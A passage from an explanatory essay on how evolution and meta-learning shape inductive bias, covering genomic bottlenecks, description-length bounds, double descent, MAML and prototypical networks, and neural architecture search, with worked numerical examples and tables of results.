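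Le (2026), in *Relocating Nonlinearity*, tested this with genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by mutation, recombination and selection. Each program turned its inputs into a single number, and Le then fitted a separate learner from scratch to predict the right answer from that number. A program's fitness depended on the learner's accuracy, and its offspring inherited the program but not what the learner had learned. Le also recorded the accuracy of the program's own output as a measure of innate skill.

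In one task, each of eight inputs was either +1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of the first four. A program can multiply those four inputs to get the answer directly, but a program that adds them is easier to evolve. The possible sums are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the right answers for these are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. The sum is a poor answer by itself, but a flexible learner can easily memorise those five pairs.

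With a random forest (a learner that combines many decision trees), the best programs' learned accuracy rose from 71% in the first generation to 100% after 100 generations, while their innate accuracy fell from 71% to 39%, which is worse than guessing. Innate skill caught up with learned skill in only four of the 63 combinations of problem and learner, and three of those four had no separate learner. The gap widened in 44 combinations.

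Learning carried no fitness penalty in Le's experiment, which probably explains much of this. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms lose fitness with every extra trial, so a right gene is always at least slightly better than a switch. Le's programs lose no fitness by relying on a learner, so selection does not favour the ones that could do without it. For animals, learning usually takes time and energy and leads to mistakes, as it does for Zador's species Y, so assimilation should be more likely. How far it goes would depend on how these drawbacks compare with the benefit of staying flexible.

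Evolution can also weaken unhelpful innate behaviour. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of simulated robots that had to find a feeding zone. Some robots had built-in reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles alongside an evolved neural network. The reflexes lowered their performance, and when evolution could adjust the reflexes' influence, it consistently reduced it. The result comes from only a few runs, and the networks' weights didn't change during the robots' lives. But it shows that innate behaviour that is sensible for a lone robot can be a handicap when two robots have to work together.

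## Does a smaller genome generalise better?

Animals often meet conditions that their ancestors never did. Shuvaev and colleagues think a small genome helps them cope because it acts as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages overfitting. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank takes nearly the opposite view, that larger and more complex systems of gene regulation generalise better and that this may be a main reason they evolved.

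### What a short description guarantees

The formal case for the small genome is a bound from learning theory. Suppose a complete description of a trained network takes L bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ]

Training error is the share of its m training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it would get wrong in an endless supply of new ones. δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, such as 0.05. ln is the natural logarithm, and multiplying by ln 2 converts bits into natural-log units. The square root is the largest gap between the two errors that the guarantee allows. It grows with L and shrinks with m.

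The proof starts with a network chosen before seeing any data. The chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²), just as a long run of coin tosses rarely strays far from half heads. But training picks a network after seeing the data, and with enough candidates, some will do well by luck. The proof therefore gives each candidate a share of the total risk, δ × 2^(−L), where L is the length of the candidate's description. These shares add up to at most δ if no description is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to the share and solving for ε gives the square root. There are few short descriptions, so a network that has one is less likely to have scored well by luck.

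*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a more general version, in which any prior over networks can replace 2^(−L).

For MNIST, m is 60,000. Take δ as 0.05 and assume that each weight takes 8 bits. A g-network of 2,000 weights then has L = 16,000, so L ln 2 is about 11,090 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. The gap is

√(11,093 / 120,000) ≈ 0.30

Listing the p-network's 600,000 weights directly takes 4.8 million bits, which gives an upper bound of about 5.3 on the gap between training and test error. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.30 would take about 18 million training images.

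A smaller genome narrows the gap between training and test error, but the resulting network usually makes more mistakes. The table applies the bound to the MNIST networks of Shuvaev and colleagues, again at 8 bits per number. It uses each compressed network's test error in place of its training error, since the two should be close for networks this constrained.

| Numbers stored | Gap | Actual test error | Approximate guarantee |
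|---|---|---|---|
| 613 | 0.17 | 21% | 38% |
| 1,353 | 0.25 | 9% | 34% |
| 1,973 | 0.30 | 6% | 36% |
| 636,010 (trained, uncompressed) | 5.4 | 2% | none |

The middle-sized genome has the best guarantee, though not by much. The uncompressed network has no guarantee, yet it makes the fewest mistakes. A weak guarantee therefore doesn't predict failure, and the bound can't show that large networks generalise badly.

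The bound also assumes that the training examples are independent and that new examples come from the same source. It doesn't cover a move from digits to clothes, so the mixed results of Shuvaev's transfer experiments neither confirm nor refute it. The bound also requires choosing the code for describing networks before seeing the data. The p-network's layout and its neurons' labels add no bits to the description only because nobody adjusted them to fit these images. Choosing the best of a thousand layouts would add about 10 bits.

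The bound is harder to apply to animals. It covers the brain as the genome builds it, and once the animal learns, a full description of the brain must include what changed. It is also unclear what m would be, because a thousand generations in one unchanging forest are not a thousand independent examples.

### Simulated evolution with and without a bottleneck

Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, tried to test the regulariser idea on the rules by which a network learns. Their networks began each trial with random weights. During the trial, each weight changed according to the activity o of the two neurons it joined:

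Δw = η (A oᵢoⱼ + B oᵢ + C oⱼ + D)

Evolution set the five numbers in each rule, η, A, B, C and D. A simulated four-legged ant travelled an average distance of 928 with its normal body when every connection had its own rule, but went nowhere when many connections had to share a small set of rules.

Palm and colleagues blame the evolutionary search, which had to find good rules and assign them to connections at the same time. A different optimiser raised the distance to 555, still well short of 928. If a network fails its training tasks, we can't use it to test whether a bottleneck improves generalisation. The experiment also limited only the number of rules. The algorithm still stored a table of how likely each connection was to use each rule, so the full description wasn't necessarily shorter.

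In parallel work, Pedersen and Risi began with one rule per connection and repeatedly merged similar ones. Palm and colleagues report that this did improve performance in unseen environments. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) criticises the merging method as computationally demanding and hard to scale. Still, it suggests that a small set of rules may be easier to find by starting with a large one.

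*How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) provides the clearest simulated evidence for regularisation, which it applied to networks of genes that regulate one another. Each network grew an insect-like body with four features, such as front wings, that could be present or absent. Eight bodies formed a family, and the environment rewarded three of them in turn, switching every 20,000 generations. At first, the networks became better at producing the three rewarded bodies and the rest of the family. Later they kept improving on the three while their match to the whole family got worse, which is overfitting.

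Adding random noise to the rewarded bodies delayed this decline. Then the simulation charged a fitness cost for connections:

fitness = benefit − λ × (average strength of connections)

With λ at 0.22, the networks evolved to produce all eight bodies, including the five selection had never rewarded. When λ was raised to 0.4, the penalty was too high for them to learn anything useful. The features in this family varied independently, which suits networks with few connections, so the same penalty might help less where features depend on one another.

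Selection can also limit complexity when complexity does not itself reduce fitness. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, simulated a population of functions with up to nine adjustable numbers, each of which turned a cue, such as temperature, into a trait. In each generation, a function's share of the population grew in proportion to its fitness. A Bayesian learner uses the same calculation to update the probability of a hypothesis.

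In any single generation, the fittest function usually came from the most complex class. But it was often a different function each time, because each had happened to fit that generation's noise. Rappeport and Nitzan express the growth of a whole class as

class fitness = fitness of its best member × (that member's share of the class before selection / its share after)

The ratio, known as the Occam factor, falls when a class has to shift heavily towards a new best member, which complex classes had to do repeatedly. In the long run, the winning class usually had about as many parameters as the rule that defined the best trait. When that rule changed often, simpler classes won because complex ones had no time to shift to their new best members.

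The simulation had no mutation, so every function that could win was there from the start. The winning class also matched the environment less closely when the functions were small neural networks.

### Double descent and Frank's argument

In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) distinguishes a nervous system that recognises only the outline of a rattlesnake from one that recognises snakes in general, and asks how evolution produces the second kind. In his analogy, regulatory connections are a system's parameters, past environments are its training data, and new environments are its test. He concludes that yeast should generalise better than bacteria, multicellular organisms better than single cells, and old regulatory circuits better than recent ones.

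His argument relies on a pattern called double descent. As a system gains parameters, its test error typically falls, then rises as it begins to fit noise. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the system has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. Past the threshold, test error falls again, even though training error is already zero.

A simplified version of an example in Wilson shows why. Suppose a learner estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of sensor readings, and in its one training example the true value is 1. If its only sensor misreads that value as 0.1, the only weight that fits is 10. The next time the value is 1, the sensor reads it correctly and the learner estimates 10.

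Now suppose there are 100 sensors, of which 99 read 1 and one reads 0.1. Many sets of weights fit this example. The set with the smallest sum of squares spreads nearly all the weight evenly over the 99 working sensors and gives almost none to the faulty one. If the value is 1 again and every sensor reads correctly, this learner predicts 1.001. It has a hundred times as many parameters as the learner with one sensor, but its error is far smaller.

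The extra sensors alone don't produce this result. A weight of 10 on the faulty sensor and 0 on the rest also fits the example, but is as bad as before. The learner also needs a preference for small weights, which gradient descent supplies in a linear model if the weights start at zero. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) likewise attributes the second descent to well-chosen inductive biases, and mentions error curves with several peaks.

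Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. He added a penalty on higher powers to a degree-15 polynomial, like the one Zador suggested for the number sequence. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as both a degree-2 polynomial and an unpenalised degree-15 one at every amount of data he tried.

There is less agreement about why large neural networks tend towards simple solutions. Frank credits this largely to the dynamics of learning, which he says lead a system towards simple, smooth solutions. Wilson thinks the particular training method matters less. He argues that in a large network, far more of the weight settings that fit the data generalise well than generalise badly. He cites an experiment that drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

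Wilson's view would support Frank's argument better, because natural selection doesn't use gradient descent. If simple solutions are easy to find at random, mutation could find them too. But the experiment used artificial networks, and Frank's argument depends on the same being true of gene regulation.

### Parameters are not bits

Double descent is consistent with the description-length bound, because the bound depends on L, the length of a description of the trained network, and a network with many parameters can have a short description. Wilson cites a bound of this kind which guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. He also reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do. He therefore explains the success of big networks with the same kind of bound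 that supports the argument for a small genome.

Shuvaev's compressed MNIST network is large but simple, in that it has a short description. A big brain that grows from a small genome could likewise have the advantages of size and still be simple.

Some disagreement remains, because Frank's parameters are not synapses. They include binding strengths and thresholds that the DNA itself encodes, so adding more of them usually makes the functional genome longer. But its effective description can stay short, since a hundred copies of one regulatory sequence take hardly more bits to describe than one. The two positions conflict only if the additional DNA carries new information and the animals generalise better because of it.

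Frank's argument also requires that genomes lie beyond the interpolation threshold, but he doesn't estimate how much "training data" selection has supplied. If each generation adds even a little, a lineage's history might contain far more data than its genome has parameters. The genome would then be on the classical side of the peak, where adding parameters can lead to overfitting. Rappeport and Nitzan's functions were certainly on that side, with at most nine numbers to fit 1,000 generations of data, so their result doesn't show what happens to much larger systems.

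Frank further assumes that biology penalises complexity only weakly, and so is likely to show the whole double descent curve. This assumption may fit some organisms better than others. In an earlier essay, *Puzzles in modern biology. V. Why are genomes overwired?*, Frank (2017) suggested that a larger genome might slow the division of bacteria, while animals' reproduction depends less on how fast their cells divide.

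### What evidence would decide it

Frank's 2026 article is a theoretical argument with no new data or simulations. Finding that yeast copes with unfamiliar conditions better than bacteria do would fit his prediction, but it wouldn't show that generalisation caused genomes to become more complex.

His 2017 essay describes two other ways that complexity could build up. In small populations, chance can preserve extra regulatory sequences that have little effect. The genome then adjusts to them, so removing them becomes harmful. Eukaryotes, the group that includes yeast, plants and animals, tend to have smaller populations than bacteria, so this process alone would make their regulation more complex. The second is robustness. If a trait depends on the average of n regulatory factors, each with variance σ², its variance is σ²/n, so every added factor makes the trait steadier. Selection on each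 factor then weakens, harmful mutations accumulate, and the organism comes to need all the factors.

A useful test would compare closely related species that differ in regulatory complexity but have similar population sizes. Researchers would raise them in conditions new to both lineages and measure how far each species' performance fell. Varied habitats would also complicate the comparison, since they might favour both complex regulation and the ability to cope with change.

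Simulations could control for all of this. Researchers could hold the size of the p-network fixed and evolve genomes of many sizes by mutation and selection alone, from far too small to fit the past environments to far larger than necessary. Testing them in held-out environments would show whether error keeps rising with genome size, as the overfitting argument predicts, or peaks and falls again, as Frank's does. Adding a penalty for each connection would show whether even a mild one removes the peak. Researchers would also need to compress each evolved genome and record its length. If the largest genomes generalised best and also compressed to the shortest files, then generalisation would improve with more parameters, as Frank argues, and with fewer bits, as Shuvaev's team argues.

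## Meta-learning as a source of inductive bias

The description-length bound applies to new examples of a task that a learner has already practised. Animals also face new tasks, such as finding food in an unfamiliar valley. Meta-learning, or training over many tasks to prepare for new ones, is machine learning's most direct counterpart of evolution's outer loop. It lets researchers see what inductive biases such a loop produces.

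### Choosing a starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method, MAML, that learns only a network's starting weights. The inner loop is ordinary gradient descent. With θ for the starting weights, the objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′), where θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Lᵢ is the error on task i, and ∇Lᵢ(θ) lists how fast that error rises as each weight increases. The step size α sets how far one round of learning moves the weights. The algorithm repeats four steps:

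1. Draw a batch of tasks.
2. For each task, start from θ and take one or a few learning steps on a handful of labelled examples, which gives θᵢ′.
3. Measure the error of θᵢ′ on other examples of the same task.
4. Shift θ in the direction that lowers the total of these errors.

Because step 3 measures error after learning, MAML can prefer a start that performs badly at first. For example, a network with a single weight θ might face two tasks with errors θ² and 9(θ − 10)², which are lowest at θ = 0 and θ = 10. The second error is steeper, so with α at 0.05, one step covers 10% of the distance to the best weight in the first task and 90% in the second.

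| Method | Starting weight | Total error before learning | Total error after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise error before learning | 9 | 90 | 65.7 |
| MAML with a shortcut | 5 | 250 | 22.5 |
| MAML | 1 | 730 | 8.1 |

MAML sets the initial parameters near the solution that learning reaches slowly and leaves the other solution to be learned. The first row matches the goal of Shuvaev and colleagues, and the last row matches the goal of Midler and Vazquez.

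The shortcut concerns step 4. The starting weight affects the final error only through the learning step, so the calculation has to run back through that step. For a single weight, the slope is

slope at θ = slope at θ′ × (1 − αL″(θ))

where L″ measures how quickly the slope itself changes. The shortcut drops the bracket. That matters a good deal in the two-task example, but hardly at all in the networks that Finn and colleagues trained. On MiniImageNet, a set of small photographs, a network had to sort pictures into five unfamiliar classes after seeing one labelled picture of each. MAML got 48.7% right and the shortcut 48.1%, where guessing would get 20%. Finn and colleagues suggest that L″ is usually close to zero in networks of this type.

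A simpler experiment shows the bias that MAML produces. Each task was to reproduce a sine wave from a few points, and the waves varied in height and horizontal position. When all the points lay in one half of the range, the MAML network still drew roughly the right wave in the other half, because its training had biased it toward sine waves. An ordinary network trained on all the waves at once could not adapt to so few points, because its training data had contained different outputs for the same input.

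### The starting point as a prior

A starting weight can play the same role as a Bayesian prior. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next one. The prior for a species' average length is a bell curve with mean 10 cm and standard deviation 3 cm, and individuals are assumed to vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. A Bayesian learner combines this prior with the three insects' average of 14.3 cm and estimates the new species' average at 13.8 cm.

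Gradient descent can reach the same figure without any explicit prior. If the estimate starts at 10 and each step covers half the remaining distance to 14.3, the estimate is 13.8 after three steps. With many more steps it would reach 14.3, and the starting point would have no influence. Stopping early keeps the estimate closer to its starting point, as a prior would.

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that this match is exact for linear regression with squared error. A few steps of gradient descent from θ give the weights φ that minimise

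‖y − Xφ‖² + (φ − θ)ᵀS⁻¹(φ − θ)

X holds the task's inputs and y the correct answers, so the first term is the error on the task. The second term penalises moving away from θ, and the matrix S sets the strength of the penalty. A Bayesian learner with a bell-curve prior centred on θ minimises the same quantity. Fewer or smaller steps strengthen the penalty, which corresponds to a narrower prior.

Their model is hierarchical because each task has its own weights φ and all the tasks share θ. MAML's outer loop estimates θ from the tasks themselves, much as a biologist could arrive at 10 cm by measuring hundreds of other species. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes.

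The correspondence has limits. Basic MAML learns only the centre of the prior, while engineers set its width by choosing the size and number of steps. S also depends on the task's inputs, whereas a Bayesian would normally fix the prior before seeing any of the task. In a deep network the prior is only implicit, so nobody can write it down, and the early-stopped weights may not be the most probable ones under it. Still, an inherited starting point can act as a prior without the system representing probabilities, and the same could be true of a newborn's brain.

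### How many tasks a learned bias needs

A bias that suits a few past tasks might not suit the next one. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) presents a theorem, first published in 2000, on how many tasks are enough to learn a bias that suits new ones. He assumed that the learner's tasks are independent random draws from an environment of related tasks. For example, one task might be recognising a particular person's face, and the environment might contain such a task for every face.

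His learner has a network with W weights that turns each input into k features. Every task shares this network but has its own output layer, which combines the features using k + 1 further weights. The learner sees n tasks with m examples of each. For the features to carry over, it is enough that

n ≥ (C/ε²) [W ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)]

m ≥ (C/ε²) [(k + 1 + W/n) ln(1/ε) + (1/n) ln(1/δ)]

where C stands for constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error that the best output layers could reach on new tasks exceeds the error on the training tasks by at most ε, on average.

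The term W/n shrinks as the number of tasks grows because the examples needed to learn the shared features are spread over all the tasks. With 10 features and 10,000 weights, k + 1 + W/n is 10,011 for a single task, 111 for a hundred tasks and 12 for ten thousand. Once the features are learned, a new task requires only enough examples to set its own 11 output weights. A single task gets no benefit from sharing. As Baxter (2020) points out in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, the ideal bias for a single task is one that already solves it, so learning the bias is the same as learning the task.

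The number of tasks needed grows with W. The genomic bottleneck may therefore have a benefit beyond the one in Shuvaev's argument, because a lineage that inherits fewer numbers would need fewer past tasks to set them reliably, provided the smaller set can still describe useful features. But the theorem gives a sufficient number of tasks, and real learners may need far fewer.

It also guarantees only the average error across new tasks, so if that average is 1%, up to a tenth of the tasks could still have an error of 10% or more. The guarantee requires the tasks to be drawn independently, and often they are not. For example, MiniImageNet's training data yields about 7.6 million different sets of five classes, but they all come from the same 64 classes.

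The outer loop also needs a bias, since it searches only the feature sets that this network can compute. Baxter calls this the hyper-bias. He argues that it is easier to get right than the bias itself, because a designer only has to believe that some good set of features exists, without knowing what they are. In an animal lineage, the corresponding limit is the range of brains that development can build.

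### Learning which things are alike

MAML affects a network's similarity standard indirectly, by way of its weights. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, made the standard itself the thing that the outer loop learns. A network f turns each item into a point in space, called its embedding. The prototype of a class is the average of its examples' embeddings:

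c_k = average of f(x) over the labelled examples x of class k

A new item probably belongs to the class with the nearest prototype. The probability of class k is proportional to e^(−d), where d is the squared distance from the item's embedding to c_k, the prototype of class k.

Suppose each berry is described by two numbers, colour and shape. Two examples of species A are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and two of species B are at (4, 2) and (6, 2). A new berry at (2, 2) matches one A berry in colour and both B berries in shape.

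If the embedding doesn't change the numbers, the prototypes are (1, 0) and (5, 2). The new berry's squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5 from A and 9 + 0 = 9 from B, so the network assigns it to A with 98% probability. If the embedding instead halves every colour value, the prototypes become (0.5, 0) and (2.5, 2), and the berry moves to (1, 2). Its squared distance is then 4.25 from A and 2.25 from B, so the network assigns it to B with 88% probability.

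The four labelled berries are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the embedding f. The outer loop trains f on many small practice tasks. For each task, it picks some classes at random, builds prototypes from a few examples, and adjusts f so that other members of those classes land nearer to their own prototype. If shape separates the classes in most practice tasks and colour does not, training will tend to shrink differences in colour. After training, the model learns a new class by averaging the embeddings of its examples, without changing any weights.

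On MiniImageNet, the method classified 49.4% of images correctly with one example per class and 68.2% with five, against 48.7% and 63.1% for MAML. Snell and colleagues still set part of the similarity standard themselves by choosing the distance measure. Accuracy fell substantially when they replaced squared distance with a measure that compares only the directions of two embeddings.

Baxter and Peter Bartlett had studied the same idea in theory. They considered environments in which all tasks have the same inputs and differ only in how they label them. Each such environment has one best distance measure for nearest-neighbour classification, and a learner can estimate it from a sample of tasks. They trained a measure on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others. The theory bears on whether different learners should come to share abstractions, because two learners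 that draw tasks from the same environment have the same best measure to aim for, however different their histories. But two species in the same habitat may not share an environment in this sense.

### What MAML learns

A good starting point could help because its weights can adapt quickly, or because it already contains features that new tasks can reuse unchanged. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training networks with MAML and then freezing layers while the networks learned new tasks. With every layer frozen except the last, accuracy on MiniImageNet fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and it fell from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The representations in those layers hardly changed during learning even when the layers were not frozen.

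The last layer has to change between tasks, because its first output might mean "dog" in one and "aeroplane" in the next. But Raghu and colleagues could remove even this layer. They compared each new picture's features with those of the labelled pictures and chose the class whose features were most similar. This method classified 48.0% of the new pictures correctly. In effect, the outer loop had produced a measure of similarity without being explicitly trained to do so.

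They then used this comparison to test features from other kinds of training:

| How the features were trained | Correct, one example per class | Correct, five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary classification of all the training classes | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| No training, random weights | 32.9% | 43.2% |
| All tasks at once with one shared output layer | 26.5% | 34.2% |

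The method in the last row does worse than no training, probably because the same output in a shared output layer has to mean different things in different tasks. But MAML's lead over ordinary classification may be specific to this setup. Raghu and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which a simpler baseline reached 48.2% on the same benchmark, slightly above MAML's 46.5%.

Two MAML networks trained from different random starts had a feature similarity of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was also 0.83 between a MAML network and one trained with a variant that adapts only the last layer. Changing the inner loop therefore made no more difference than changing the random start. A second measure gave only about 0.5 for both comparisons, so the degree of similarity depends on the measure used.

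Feature reuse makes sense when new tasks resemble old ones, and here both used photographs of everyday things. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, which changes the features by adapting every layer except the last, outperforms MAML when the new tasks come from a different dataset. Raghu's finding is therefore best read as applying to familiar kinds of task. For animals, it suggests that a lineage in a stable habitat could inherit its features and need to learn little, while a move to a new habitat would favor brains whose features can change.

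### Evolving the learning rule

An outer loop can also leave the starting weights random and shape the rule that changes them. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* starts from a rule much like the one Palm and colleagues used, with four inherited numbers, A, B, C and D, for every connection. Such a genome is larger than the network it serves. The new method splits each of the four numbers into a factor that belongs to the sending neuron and a factor that belongs to the receiving one:

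A_ij = a_i × a′_j

It does the same for B, C and D. For 64 neurons connected to 64 others, this reduces the inherited numbers from 16,384 to 512. A single extra unit, which the team compares to a dopamine neuron, speeds up, slows down or reverses the changes across a whole layer.

The networks had to find the goal in randomly generated mazes. They could see only the nine squares around them and had eight attempts at each maze, so they had to remember what they found. The best compressed network inherited 1,347 numbers, which controlled 5,120 quantities that changed during its life. The main comparison was a recurrent network with 20,805 inherited weights, which could learn only through 128 values of internal activity. The compressed network did slightly worse than the recurrent network in the smallest mazes and better in the two larger sizes.

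The rival began well but stopped improving by about the third attempt. The compressed network began badly because its connections were random, but in the largest mazes it was still improving on the eighth. It also had 40 times as much changeable memory as the rival, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its small genome. However, an uncompressed version with the same memory and 20,743 inherited numbers did worse than the compressed one. The team suspects that evolution struggled to search so many numbers or overfitted its training mazes. Shrinking the genome further, to 707 numbers and a smaller network, made performance much worse. The team evolved each kind of network only twice, so small differences between them mean little.

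### Meta-learned models of human thought

Binz and colleagues propose meta-learning as a way to model how people learn. They train a recurrent network on thousands of simulated insect species. It reads the lengths of a few insects, one at a time, and predicts the next. Training adjusts the weights to maximise

average of log q(next length | lengths so far)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the length that actually comes next. A theorem that the statistician John Aitchison proved in 1975 says that, averaged over all the species a learner might meet, no method scores higher on this measure than Bayesian inference. A network that gets close to the best possible score must therefore make nearly Bayesian predictions. For the three insects above, those would centre on 13.8 cm with a standard deviation of 2.3 cm. Nobody gives the network the figures of 10 cm and 3 cm, which it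 has to pick up from the simulated species. After training its weights stay fixed, and it learns about a new species through changes in its internal activity, as Lange and Sprekeler's networks did. No theorem guarantees that training will find the best weights, but in practice such networks often come close.

Binz and colleagues argue that meta-learning extends Bayesian models of thought to problems where the exact calculation would take too long or where nobody can write down the prior. Researchers can also make the meta-learned network smaller to imitate people's limited memory, or design it to resemble the brain.

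Meta-learning can be a theory of how people become better learners over time, or just a tool for building a learner to compare with people. A close match between the two supports using meta-learning as a tool but is little evidence for the theory, because the same biases could come from evolution, childhood or both.

When the article appeared in a journal in 2024, Calderan and Visalli objected that choosing the training environments is as much an assumption as choosing a prior, so meta-learning has no special advantage on problems too open-ended for Bayesian models. Székely and Orbán argued that matching predictions is too weak a test, because Bayesian models are also meant to describe what people represent internally.

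In 2025 Binz and a larger team fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices better than existing models in nearly all of the experiments. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied that Centaur can also recall far longer strings of digits than any person, so its good predictions don't show that it works as people do. Because Centaur learned from human answers, its success can't show where human inductive biases come from. A network trained only on simulated insects could at least show that a given environment is enough to produce a given bias.

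### The comparison with evolution

Meta-learning works over many tasks, much as evolution works over many lifetimes. Both pass on a starting point but not what each learner then learns. MAML, for example, uses the parameters adapted to each task, θᵢ′, to improve the shared initialization θ, then discards them. Both processes can also select a starting point by how well learners perform after learning.

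MAML and natural selection differ in how the outer loop receives its feedback. MAML calculates back through the inner loop to find the direction in which to change each starting weight. Even the shortcut uses the slope of the error at θ′. Natural selection has nothing comparable. The maze experiment shows that an outer loop can work without gradients, but it took about 65 million simulated lives to set 1,347 numbers, with 360 genomes tried on 12 mazes in each of at least 15,000 generations.

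MAML also differs from evolution in that it passes every starting weight to the next generation, so it has no bottleneck. The compressed plasticity rules are closer to a genome in this respect.

All these experiments, including the maze experiment, also differ from evolution in that people choose the tasks, so the resulting bias reflects their choices. The designers mark where each task begins and ends, usually weight all tasks equally, and draw the test tasks from a similar source. An animal's life is continuous, with no predefined tasks, and selection gives most weight to whatever affects survival and reproduction. Predators and prey evolve too, so a lineage's descendants may face different problems from the ones that shaped it. Baxter's guarantee doesn't cover that case, because it requires old and new tasks to come from the same environment.

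## Architecture and architecture search as sources of inductive bias

MAML learns a network's starting weights, but people choose the architecture before MAML's outer loop begins. That choice determines which functions the network can compute and which of those it can easily learn. Researchers have also built outer loops that search over architectures.

### What a convolution assumes

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. A dense layer, in which each of 784 units receives every pixel, needs 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. A convolutional layer with the same number of units can work with 9. Each unit looks at a 3-by-3 patch, and all the units share one set of nine weights, called a filter. The unit at row i and column j computes

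y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) x(i + a, j + b)

where a and b each run from −1 to 1, x holds the pixels and w the nine weights.

Restricting each unit to a small patch assumes that only neighbouring pixels are worth combining, and it cuts the number of weights from 614,656 to about 7,000. Using the same filter at every position assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, and it cuts the number to 9. A dense layer could compute the same function, but training would have to set more than 600,000 weights to zero and make the rest repeat. Practical networks use many filters per layer, but even 64 filters need only 576 weights here.

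These assumptions help only when they are true of the images. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not make the digits harder for a dense network to learn, because it has no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels. A convolutional network would lose its advantage. Position can also matter in ordinary pictures, such as a chess diagram, where a pawn one step from promotion is worth far more than a pawn on its starting square.

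A convolution is also a wiring rule, since nine numbers can specify the connections of a layer of a million units. Fruit flies seem to use rules of this kind. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* compares the fly's optic lobe, which processes vision, to a convolutional network. It describes a regular hexagonal lattice of columns, in which the neurons of one type act together like the output of one filter. Flies raised in darkness show only subtle changes in visual behaviour, so visual experience probably does little to set these connections, though spontaneous activity before the fly emerges might help set them.

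The comparison fits mammals less well. In *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (xcorr, 2021), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault called weight sharing a crude approximation of early vision. Human eyes, for example, see much finer detail at the centre of gaze than at the edges, so the same filter can't work equally well everywhere.

### Searching for an architecture

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of possible designs. The search method determines which of them to try. The evaluation method estimates how good each one is, by training it fully, training it briefly or using weights from other candidates.

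Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, began with 1,000 inaccurate networks, each with a single layer and no convolutions. At each step, a computer picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one and copied the other with a random change, such as an extra convolution or a different filter size. It then trained the copy briefly and added it to the population. The best network from five runs classified 94.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Two leading hand-designed networks, ResNet and DenseNet, scored 93.4% and 96.7%.

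Copying and deleting networks at random reached only 87.3% accuracy, so selection mattered a great deal. Copies normally inherited their parent's trained weights wherever the layers still matched, a Lamarckian form of inheritance. Without it, a single run reached 92.2% in the same time.

The team started from poor networks to avoid "rigging" the experiment, but they chose the possible changes to resemble what a human designer might try. Every link between layers either passed its input on unchanged or was a convolution. Evolution decided where the convolutions went, but it didn't have to discover weight sharing, which is built into convolutions.

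*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used evolution to design less of the network. Every network was a stack of repeated modules, called cells, and evolution designed only two kinds of cell. Each cell combined pairs of earlier results five times. For each pair, the search chose the two results and one of eight operations to apply to each. The two cells together have about 3 × 10²⁹ possible descriptions, so specifying one takes 98 bits, which would fit in 49 letters of DNA. People chose everything else, including the arrangement of the cells and the list of operations.

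The search tried 20,000 networks on 450 graphics processors (GPUs) over about a week. The team then enlarged the best design by hand and trained it on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, where it set a record accuracy of 83.9%. During the search, copies inherited only the architecture and trained from scratch. The algorithm always deleted the oldest network, so a design could survive only if its copies kept training well. This favoured designs that learned reliably over those that had scored well once by luck.

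### How well random search does

Evolution beat random search in the 2018 experiment. Li and Talwalkar suspected that other published comparisons were unfair to random search, since one comparison had tried only a single random architecture and another only 24. They gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS, a leading method that uses gradient descent to choose among operations. The table shows the average CIFAR-10 error of the design each method chose.

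| Method | GPU-days | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 24 architectures (earlier baseline) | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random search, over 700 architectures, stopping poor ones early | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weights shared between candidates | 9.7 | 2.85% |
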